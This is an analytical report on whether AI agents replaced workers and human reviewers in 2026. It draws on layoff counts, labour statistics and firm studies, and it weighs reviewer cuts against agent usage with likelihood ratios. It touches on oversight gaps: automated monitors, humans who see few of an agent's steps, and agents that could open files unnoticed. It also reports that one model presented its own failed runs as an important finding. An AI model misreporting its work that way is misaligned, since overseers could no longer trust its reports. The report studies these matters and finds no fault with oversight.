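The date matters even more, because both surveys of executives date from January 2026 or earlier and coding agents have improved greatly since, as Block's figures for April and June suggest. An executive who truthfully told a researcher in December 2025 that no system could replace the engineers might have had such a system by the summer.

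A company can therefore cut jobs before its AI tools can do the work, and the tools can take over that work later. Block's February layoffs probably went beyond what its tools could do that month. By autumn the tools may have caught up in engineering, which would make Dorsey's claim more accurate in November than when he made it. The claim could also have become less accurate, if the remaining staff have been working unsustainably hard.

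Companies could resolve much of this by saying how many job cuts each cause explains. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University gives Quartz (2026) the example of a company that cuts 500 positions and attributes about 150 to automating specific back-office tasks and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Outsiders could then check whether automating those tasks accounts for the 150 cuts. A similar breakdown of Block's 4,000 job cuts would be more useful than its profit figures.

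### Amazon puts a human check back

A company's procedures can also show that it removed too much checking, even if it rehires no one. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its engineers together after a series of outages, including one that disrupted its shopping site for hours. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior colleague to approve changes they made with AI. Amazon disputed the account of AI's role, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

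If Amazon is right about the causes, the outages are poor evidence that AI-written code is unsafe. The reported approval rule would still matter because it moves some of Amazon's engineering work back towards human review, a change that wouldn't appear in any layoff count or agent usage figure. The outages came after Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, but the timing doesn't show that the cuts caused them.

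A rule like this only works if enough senior engineers remain to apply it. If one of them has to approve ten changes a day from each of eight colleagues, she has six minutes for each change, even if she does nothing else for eight hours. A company that has just cut a layer of experienced staff may find it easy to require approval again but have much more trouble getting each change properly reviewed.

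## Checking the claims against national data and employer surveys

Accounts, memos and procedures can show what happened at Block or Amazon, but not whether those companies are typical, which national data can help establish. It is most important to separate what employers announce from what statisticians measure, because the two have given very different impressions in 2026.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

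Most news reports about AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US-based employers. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive, and record the reason the employer gives. The firm has tracked AI as a reason since 2023.

The count includes the whole cut in the month it is announced, even if the jobs will go over several years. CME Group (2026), a financial exchange company that publishes guides to economic data, warns that some of these cuts are unfilled vacancies and that others may never happen. The count also misses jobs that a firm eliminates in small batches.

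Deciding which job cuts to attribute to AI takes judgement, as two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July show. Visa linked a 7 percent cut to a drive for efficiency and said that AI would change how its work is done. Challenger treated this as a straightforward AI cut, although the wording suggests that Visa was anticipating AI's effects. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 utilization review nurses after adopting Datavant software. The nurses' union said AI had replaced them, which the hospital called misleading. Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

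Andy Challenger has said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. The AI total therefore combines jobs that AI has replaced, jobs cut because employers expect AI to replace them, and jobs cut to pay for AI. Although the total is a good record of how often employers mention AI when they cut jobs, it doesn't reliably show how much work agents have taken over.

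Employers have also changed their wording. HR Dive reported that Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 20,000 job cuts in the first half of 2025 to technology, but only 75 explicitly to AI. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives full-year totals of 54,836 for AI and only 20,219 for technological updates. Cuts attributed to AI therefore seem to have risen more than 700-fold from the first half to the second, while cuts attributed to technology of any kind, including AI, rose less than threefold. Andy Challenger thinks that naming AI can win over investors and put off employees, and that companies have gone from hedging to citing it aggressively.

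### From 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November

In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI, or 28 percent of the month's total. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) reports 142,393 AI-attributed cuts for the first 11 months, about 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier. The count since 2023 is 214,218, according to 中财网. This equals the 142,393 cuts in 2026 plus the 71,825 that Challenger's December 2025 report gave up to the end of that year.

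The table shows how unevenly these cuts were spread across the months. The September AI figure is the annual total minus the figures for the other months.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
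| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements can dominate a month's figures, so swings like the one between August and November don't show that agents became more or less useful. Procter & Gamble's plan probably dominated November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), Challenger's account of that month's figures, reports 16,807 cuts at consumer-products companies, the most in any month since at least 2012, and mentions P&G's plan as the example. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later.

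P&G's target is roughly 10,400 to 15,600 job cuts, although these are spread over 35 countries. If Challenger counted all of them under AI, P&G accounted for between half and three-quarters of the November AI figure. Without those cuts, November's AI total would have been between 5,400 and 10,600, still at least four times October's.

Insurers are the other newcomers. They announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for the industry and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger said that consumer-products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The industry figures support him. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so even if all of those were attributed to AI, two-thirds of the AI cuts would have come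 from other industries. But long-term plans are mostly forecasts, so the spread to new industries is better evidence of what managers expect than of what agents already do there.

The lull before November may also partly reflect how companies labelled their cuts. In August, cuts attributed to AI fell by more than two-thirds, while those attributed to "restructuring" jumped from 2,815 to about 16,000, based on running totals in the July report and in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). The two sets of cuts may have come from different companies, but a firm that reorganises around AI could honestly cite either "AI" or "restructuring". Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as disclosure rules like New York's spread.

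#### Fewer cuts overall

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41 percent from 1,170,821 in the same period of 2025. Much of that fall came from the federal government, where the DOGE programme accounted for 293,753 announced cuts in 2025 and few similar cuts followed in 2026. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by a little under a quarter.

Over the same period, job cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while private employers' cuts for all other reasons fell by nearly 300,000. Total private cuts therefore fell, when they should have risen if AI had been adding layoffs to the usual number. The fall fits either a small AI effect in a good year for job security or some relabelling of cuts that would have happened anyway.

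### Measured employment

Official figures for November show that employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Job numbers come from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can diverge for a month. Unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work. 24/7 Wall St. reports that, around the same time, new claims for unemployment benefits dropped to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969.

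Very low unemployment claims and no job growth together mean that firms are dismissing few people and hiring few. Claims don't capture every job loss right away, because freelancers usually can't file and severance pay delays claims in some states. But these gaps could not account for millions of newly displaced workers missing from the data.

The low level of hiring is harder to dismiss. A company that uses agents to avoid recruiting would not add to jobless claims or to Challenger's count, and it would slow job growth in the same way as an employer that hires less out of caution.

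#### Oxford Economics and productivity

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, proposed a simple test in January 2026. If AI were replacing workers at scale, each remaining worker should produce more, so productivity growth should speed up. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm found that productivity growth had slowed, and concluded that companies weren't replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

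It also pointed out that AI accounted for only 4.5 percent of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025. The share is now about 21 percent, which makes that argument much weaker. Its comparison of AI cuts with total job losses has held up better. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in a typical month, and Challenger's AI cuts have averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 percent of that.

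The productivity test can detect mass replacement but nothing smaller. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If all 142,393 of this year's AI cuts had taken place in the US and agents had taken over all the work, output per worker would have risen by about 0.09 percent, too little to distinguish from the ordinary movement of the figures. A failed test in January would therefore be almost no evidence about whether a company such as Salesforce really replaced its support staff.

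#### The Yale Budget Lab and the mix of jobs

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for disruption in the kinds of jobs Americans hold. Its measure adds up the changes in each occupation's share of all workers and halves the result:

**change in mix = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|**

If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers and nurses rise from 10 to 12 percent, the mix has changed by 2 percent. The researchers compare the speed of change since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with earlier periods. They also check whether unemployed people from jobs highly exposed to AI are taking longer to find work.

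A report from the lab directed by Martha Gimbel, covered in February 2026, found that the mix of jobs had not changed fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that exposed workers were unemployed for about as long as before. Gimbel says in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that "any of this can change". She expects a recession to be the next big test, because it would push firms to adopt AI faster.

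Both studies describe the economy before most of the agents discussed here were at work. Block's February layoffs, its spring surge in code and TikTok's latest moderation figures all came later. More recently, in October 2026, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analysis company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that AI replacing workers "en masse" was something "we are not seeing" in the labour data. Her statement comes with no figures, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the benefit claims. It also doesn't rule out replacement on a smaller scale.

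### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow millions of workers from before ChatGPT's release into 2025. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared age groups within them.

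Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. A revision in November 2025 put the relative fall at 16 percent. For example, if employment grew by 5 percent in the least exposed occupations and shrank by 12 percent in the most exposed, the relative fall would be about 16 percent. Employment among older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew.

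Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as the decline began, and that technology companies had over-hired. The study partly addresses this objection by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result. But a firm short of cash may cancel its software projects first and keep hiring for its warehouses, and the comparison would not remove that effect.

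Oxford Economics offers another explanation for young graduates' troubles, a glut of people with degrees. That could explain why graduate unemployment reached 5.5 percent in March 2025, but it explains less convincingly why young people in exposed jobs did worse than those in other jobs at the same firm. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, raise a stronger objection. In 2025 they used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

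Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study would be evidence about the people who produce work, not those who review it. New programmers and support staff mostly do work that someone more senior checks. If AI were drafting that work and experienced people were still reviewing it, we would expect employers to cut these junior jobs and keep older staff. A decline among older workers would be a more worrying sign that agents were working unsupervised.

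### What employers tell researchers

Executives have less reason to exaggerate in a survey that promises anonymity, because investors won't see their answers. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the broadest such survey, covering almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

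The executives expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. In the US, that would be about 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month, more than twice the rate at which Challenger has been counting AI cuts. The two figures are consistent, because firms could also reduce employment by leaving posts empty. The expected loss would be much smaller than the number of people who change or lose jobs anyway.

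The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar gap between past and expected layoffs in its region in 2025. Only 1 percent of service firms said they had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, while 13 percent expected to do so in the next six.

These answers are hard to reconcile with companies' public statements unless a few large employers account for most AI layoffs. That is probably the case, and surveys that count firms instead of jobs, like Gartner's, would not show it. The executives and the New York firms also answered before spring 2026.

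### Looking for reviewers in the statistics

None of these sources separates people who did the work from people who checked it. Official statistics classify workers by occupation, and "reviewer" is not an occupation. The Montefiore utilization review nurses, for example, checked whether patients' care was necessary and properly documented, but a statistician would most likely count them among more than three million registered nurses.

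The nearest substitute is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures for occupations in which checking is a large part of the job. The figures below are rounded and describe 2024, so they are a baseline from before the agents of 2026.

| Occupation | US jobs in 2024 | Why it is an imperfect guide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | About 1.6 million | Most accountants prepare accounts and do not audit them |
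| Compliance officers | About 400,000 | New regulations create jobs whatever AI can do |
| Claims adjusters and examiners | About 350,000 | Many decide claims themselves, and storms change the workload |
| Software testers | About 200,000 | Developers do much of the testing |
| Proofreaders | Under 15,000 | The occupation was shrinking long before AI agents |

In projections published in 2025, the Bureau expected that over ten years the first two groups would grow slowly, testers would grow by around 10 percent, and claims staff would shrink by about 5 percent. It did not foresee a collapse in checking jobs, but a forecast from 2025 is weak evidence about what firms have done since.

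The most recent sign in the data comes from insurance, which employs many claims examiners. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurers cut jobs in November 2026 for the 13th month in a row. The decline therefore began around November 2025, a year before the record wave of announcements, so those announcements can't have caused most of it. The cause might be AI, fewer claims, weaker sales or the transfer of back-office work to another country. The industry total also includes sales agents and call-centre staff, who are mostly producers.

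#### A better comparison

It helps to compare the number of people in a checking occupation with the number whose work they check. Suppose that over two years the number of software developers falls by 5 percent and the number of testers by 20 percent. That leaves about 16 percent fewer testers per developer. A drop in the amount of software being written should have reduced both groups by similar percentages, so something else has changed in how firms check code.

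Relocation could still explain a fall in American testing jobs. If a bank moves its testing to India, the American figure falls while people go on checking every release. In national employment data, this looks the same as a real loss of checking.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that human review has been removed when it has moved to people in other occupations. An engineer at Block who used to write code and now decides whether to release an agent's changes has become a reviewer without changing occupation. The number of testers nationally could therefore fall sharply while people spend more hours checking software. Job adverts are more useful than employment figures for detecting this because they describe tasks. A researcher could measure what share of adverts for engineers ask for experience reviewing AI-written code, and whether that share grows as adverts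 for testers disappear.

Small occupations are also hard to measure quickly. In the government's monthly household survey, each employed respondent represents roughly 3,000 workers, so about 65 respondents would be software testers. Chance alone could easily make that number 25 percent too high or too low. The Bureau's larger survey of employers is more precise, but it pools answers collected over three years, so a sharp drop in 2026 would take a while to show up fully.

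### Large losses and small ones

National data rule out mass displacement so far. If agents had put even 2 percent of American employees (more than three million people) out of work this year, unemployment would probably be above 4 percent, and benefit claims would probably not be at their lowest since 1969. The 142,393 announced cuts therefore do not prove a jobs collapse, whatever agents can do.

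But the same data can't show that a particular company's claim is false. Block's 4,000 layoffs equal about a quarter of 1 percent of the Americans who lose their jobs in a typical month. The national figures would look the same whether agents had taken over all of that work or none of it.

Job losses among reviewers are even harder to detect in national data. If a tenth of all compliance officers, claims examiners and software testers, about 95,000 people, lost their jobs to AI and moved into other occupations, the Yale measure would change by about 0.06 percent. Thousands of firms could therefore stop checking what their agents do without noticeably changing any national statistic.

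## Weighing reviewer removal against growth in agent usage

National statistics can't settle a claim about one company, so outsiders have to weigh evidence from the company itself. They can often find out whether it is using agents more, and sometimes whether it has cut the people who check the agents' work. Cuts to reviewers are stronger evidence than a rise in usage that agents now do the work acceptably without supervision, but only if the company wasn't short of money. If it was, the two are about equally weak evidence.

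The likelihood ratio measures how strong evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose agent usage is rising at nine in ten firms whose agents work well unsupervised, and at seven in ten of all other firms. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence was worthless.

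### Usage can rise while people keep checking

Usage figures are easy to find and nearly always go up. Coding agents are active in more than twice the share of GitHub projects that they were in late 2025, and the average Claude Code user works with it for 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare's AI usage rose 600 percent. None of these figures measures how much of the resulting work a person reads.

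Agent usage can reach high levels while people still review the work. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code and that human code review has become the new bottleneck, which means people are still reviewing code there.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs and how well people oversee the agents. 吕 (2026) reports the figures in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise, check the result and make the final decision. For example, an engineer can tell Claude to fix a data pipeline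 that failed overnight. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The definition of "led" includes supervision, though, so the 26 percent figure doesn't measure how carefully people supervise. Anthropic also acknowledges that the line between work Claude leads and work it shares is subjective.

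Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any time in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. Other software flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and roughly 50 of those reach a person after filtering. People may therefore check the finished work but see almost none of the steps. An engineer who reviews Claude's repair, for example, might not notice that Claude had opened a file it had no reason to open.

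#### More code than software

Software releases have so far risen much less than coding activity. They should rise nearly as fast if agents were writing and releasing software unsupervised. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). Coding activity rose 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But these developers started only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases than developers without AI, according to MIT Sloan. New apps reached the app stores, but total app usage didn't increase.

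Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows what that implies. If A is the AI's contribution, H is the human contribution and the two have equal weight, then:

**output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Suppose A and H both start at 1. If A rises 180 percent to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even with unlimited AI, it would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

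Review may not be the bottleneck, since people also decide what to build, talk to customers and sell the product. The gap between code and releases is therefore good evidence that people still limit the process, but weaker evidence that they read the code.

#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a business software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The researchers followed 802 developers until April 2026, when the average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes, and the share the company later had to reverse hadn't risen.

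Usage grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while changes per developer rose 1.7-fold. Using spending to measure the agents' contribution would have overstated its growth more than tenfold.

The company also had half as many reviewers again as before, but more than three times as many changes to review.

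| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review therefore rose from 11 to 32 percent. Since the total tripled, the number of such changes rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before but couldn't keep up with the increase.

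At this company, both agent usage and the number of reviewers were poor guides to how much work people still reviewed. Spending on agents rose 20-fold while a person still reviewed most changes. Unreviewed work rose ninefold while the number of reviewers grew, so someone waiting for reviewer cuts would have missed the increase.

The steady reversal rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that human review was unnecessary. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the rate doesn't capture outages or code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects.

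#### When usage becomes more informative

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a weaker form of the same pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. For changes with signs of AI, the typical rate was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people seem to account for it.

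The review rate fell below 30 percent among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". The same group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

Extreme agent usage is better evidence than ordinary growth that human review has been removed. If one engineer completes 100 substantial changes a day, no colleague has time to read them all, even if company policy requires review. The useful figure is the amount of agent work per available reviewer.

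### What a firm risks when it removes reviewers

A firm can use agents more at little risk if people still check the results. Removing the check is a bigger commitment because the firm then has to accept the consequences of the agents' mistakes.

Reviewing a case is worth the money when

**e × d × L > c**

where e is the agent's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from each error that gets through and c is the cost of reviewing one case. At the refund shop, a clerk who earns $25 an hour and spends two minutes and 24 seconds on each refund costs $1 per case. If the agent gets 5 percent of refunds wrong, the clerk catches 60 percent of those and each would lose the shop $60, her work saves $1.80 per refund. The shop should keep her.

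A manager who understands these figures and still dismisses her must think the agent's error rate is below c ÷ (d × L), or about 2.8 percent. If each mistake cost $6,000, he would have to think it was below 0.028 percent, or one in 3,600. Removing a reviewer is therefore a much stronger sign of confidence in the agent where mistakes are expensive.

This reasoning only works if the firm pays for the mistakes. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses $60 and the shop keeps it. A firm may be willing to stop checking for such errors, however common they are.

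Reviewers can also be hard to replace. A shop can train a new refund clerk in a few weeks, but a bank may need years to replace an auditor who knows where its accounts have gone wrong before, so a careful firm would want good evidence before letting such an auditor go.

Economic theory gives another reason to take the loss of reviewers seriously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, but verification remains expensive because mistakes can take a long time to appear and few experts can spot them. On this view, checking should be among the last parts of a job to be automated, so a firm that can safely do without human review is further along in automation than one that has only automated production.

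### Why a firm may remove them anyway

The same theory also gives the best argument against relying on this signpost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that as automation gets cheaper, firms will deploy agents without verifying their work and let hidden risks build up. They would remove reviewers because reviewers are expensive, whether or not the agents are good enough to work without them.

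Suppose a support employee at the refund shop used to prepare each decision for $4 and the clerk checked it for $1, so the check made up 20 percent of the cost. If an agent prepares the decision for five cents, the check makes up 95 percent. The clerk's work is as useful as before, but a manager looking for savings has little else to cut.

Financial pressure makes this worse, because the savings come this quarter and many of the losses come later. A start-up that expects to run out of money within a year has little reason to worry about an audit failure three years away. Some managers also accept more risk than others.

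Sometimes the reviewers weren't catching many errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, and that an automated check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, and the 97 percent doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands. But if a reviewer approves nearly everything, the escaped-error formula implies that little will change when she leaves. Her departure is then much stronger evidence that the check was poor than that the agent is good.

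Job cuts may also lag behind the change in review. Meta's risk reviewers lost their jobs months after human review had stopped being the default. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some changes were going through AI review and automatic approval by the end of the study, with no reported cut in reviewers. A firm that moves its reviewers to other work, or gives them ten times as much to check, may never announce a cut.

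### A worked comparison

The hypothesis is that *agents do this work unsupervised at acceptable quality*. Suppose an outsider initially gives this a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 0.25 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The probabilities in the table are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
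|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent usage rises | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
| A healthy firm removes reviewers | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Quality then holds for a year and nobody replaces them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 77% |
| A firm under pressure removes reviewers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 24% |

The third row starts from the 45 percent in the second row, and the others start from 20 percent. For the healthy firm, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.83 when it removes the reviewers, then to 3.3 after the good year.

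Rising agent usage has an estimated probability of 0.7 even if the hypothesis is false, because most firms are using agents more whether or not anyone checks the agents' work. Reviewer removal has an estimated probability of only 0.5 if the hypothesis is true, since some firms will give reviewers other work or let them leave gradually. If the hypothesis is false, the estimate for reviewer removal is 0.15 at a healthy firm, which has less reason to take the risk but may still outsource the checking or make a mistake. The estimate rises to 0.4 at a firm under pressure, because such a firm cuts all kinds of staff.

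The probability that quality falls during the year, or that the firm quietly hires new reviewers, is 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. If either happens, the estimate drops from 45 percent to 17 percent, slightly below where it began. For the firm under pressure, a good year raises the estimate from 24 to 56 percent. Events after the cut therefore affect the estimate more than the firm's finances at the time.

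A lack of growth in agent usage lowers the estimate more than keeping reviewers does. If a firm's agent usage isn't rising, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.3, and the estimate falls from 20 to 8 percent. If a healthy firm keeps its reviewers, the estimate falls only to 13 percent by the same method. A firm that barely runs agents can't have handed them much work, but a firm with excellent agents may keep its reviewers out of caution or because the law requires them.

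#### Unsupervised and good are different things

The hypothesis claims that agents work unsupervised and that they work well. The loss of reviewers mainly supports the first claim. Suppose the hypothesis has an 80 percent chance of being false, made up of a 15 percent chance that agents work unsupervised but badly and a 65 percent chance that people still check them. Suppose also that firms with unsupervised agents remove reviewers equally often whether the agents work well or badly.

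After a healthy firm removes its reviewers, the probability that its agents are unsupervised rises from 35 to about 79 percent. That total includes a 45 percent chance that they are unsupervised and do acceptable work, and a 34 percent chance that they are unsupervised and do not. The remaining 21 percent is the chance that people still check the work. If the agents are unsupervised, the probability that their work is acceptable is still 57 percent, and only evidence about the work itself can change that.

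#### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the healthy firm.

| Change | After the reviewers go | After a good year as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 77% |
| Starting estimate is 10%, not 20% | 27% | 60% |
| Starting estimate is 40% | 69% | 90% |
| Removal has probability 0.05 if false, not 0.15 | 71% | 91% |
| Removal has probability 0.3 if false | 29% | 63% |
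| Removal has probability 0.3 if true, not 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Removal has probability 0.8 if true | 57% | 84% |

The comparison between the two signposts depends most on how often a firm would remove reviewers if its agents were not ready. A signpost's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of seeing it when agents aren't ready. That probability is 0.7 for rising usage, so its ratio could be at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, even if usage rose at every firm whose agents work well unsupervised. For rising usage to be as informative as a reviewer cut at a healthy firm, the probability would have to be about 0.27.

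An outsider can therefore improve the estimate most by looking for other reasons for the cut. A company is more likely to cut reviewers, even if its agents aren't good, when its revenue is falling, it has borrowed heavily, it has recently dismissed many people in unrelated departments, or its chief executive sells agents.

Two conditions must also hold for these numbers to apply. First, the lost reviewers must have been checking an agent's work, since cutting reviewers who check employees mainly shows trust in AI as a checker. Second, each piece of evidence must add new information, so ten news stories about one announcement count as one piece. Similarly, if a firm removes reviewers and then reports that its agents are handling more cases, the increase is largely a result of the removal and should add little further evidence.

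### Better measures than either

The best single measure would be minutes of human review per completed task, at a constant error rate. The refund shop's five clerks work 2,400 minutes a day between them. If they spend it all checking 1,000 refunds, the figure is 2.4 minutes per refund. If the shop keeps one clerk to check a sample of those refunds, the figure falls to 0.48 minutes.

Unlike a count of reviewers, this measure includes contractors, and engineers and support staff who now check an agent's work without a change of job title. It also falls when a firm keeps every reviewer but gives them more to do. The company He and colleagues studied had 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes. If each reviewer spent as long on review as before, the minutes per change fell by about half. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the time per line may have fallen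 by more than two-thirds.

The error rate has to stay the same because review time can fall for good or bad reasons. The shop's agent used to get 5 percent of refunds wrong, and a careful clerk corrected enough of them that only 2 percent were wrong when they went out. If the shop removes her and the error rate stays at 2 percent, the agent must have improved a great deal. If the rate rises to 5 percent, the shop has lost its check and the agent is no better. The mix of cases has to stay the same too, or the shop could lower both review time and the error rate by sending the agent more easy refunds.

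Few firms record the time people spend reviewing, though elapsed time is easier to find. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion, but that includes hours when nobody was looking at them. The law requires TikTok to publish how many moderators it has, but not how many minutes they spend on each decision.

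#### How often people step in

An intervention rate is the share of an agent's tasks or actions that a person stops or corrects. It is easier to record than review time but harder to interpret. If reviewers never overrule correct work, the agent's error rate is the intervention rate divided by the share of errors they catch. Suppose the refund clerk sends back 3 percent of the agent's decisions. The agent is wrong 5 percent of the time if she catches 60 percent of its errors, and 30 percent of the time if she catches only 10 percent. A firm has to test its reviewers, for example with planted mistakes, to find out what share of errors they catch.

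A falling rate may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped looking. A rising rate is also ambiguous. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often while approving fewer steps, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. Both measures are needed, because the increase in interruptions alone could be mistaken for a worse agent, and the drop in approvals alone for an end to supervision.

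Figures for interventions by software have the same problem. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. 杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that this is neither an error rate nor a rate of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic could double the rate by making the monitor stricter.

Frequent human involvement doesn't prove that the agent needs help. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning models could work with more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Digital Watch reports that top users let Claude Code work for more than 40 minutes at a time. But an agent may finish five hours of human work in under an hour, so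 comparing the two figures can exaggerate the gap.

### Checking the ranking against Epoch AI's tests

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every piece of work would have needed revision or been sent back.

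In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

These results support a low likelihood ratio for usage. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements is still useful as a draft, so a firm could use agents for every task of this kind and still need a person to check every result. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it.

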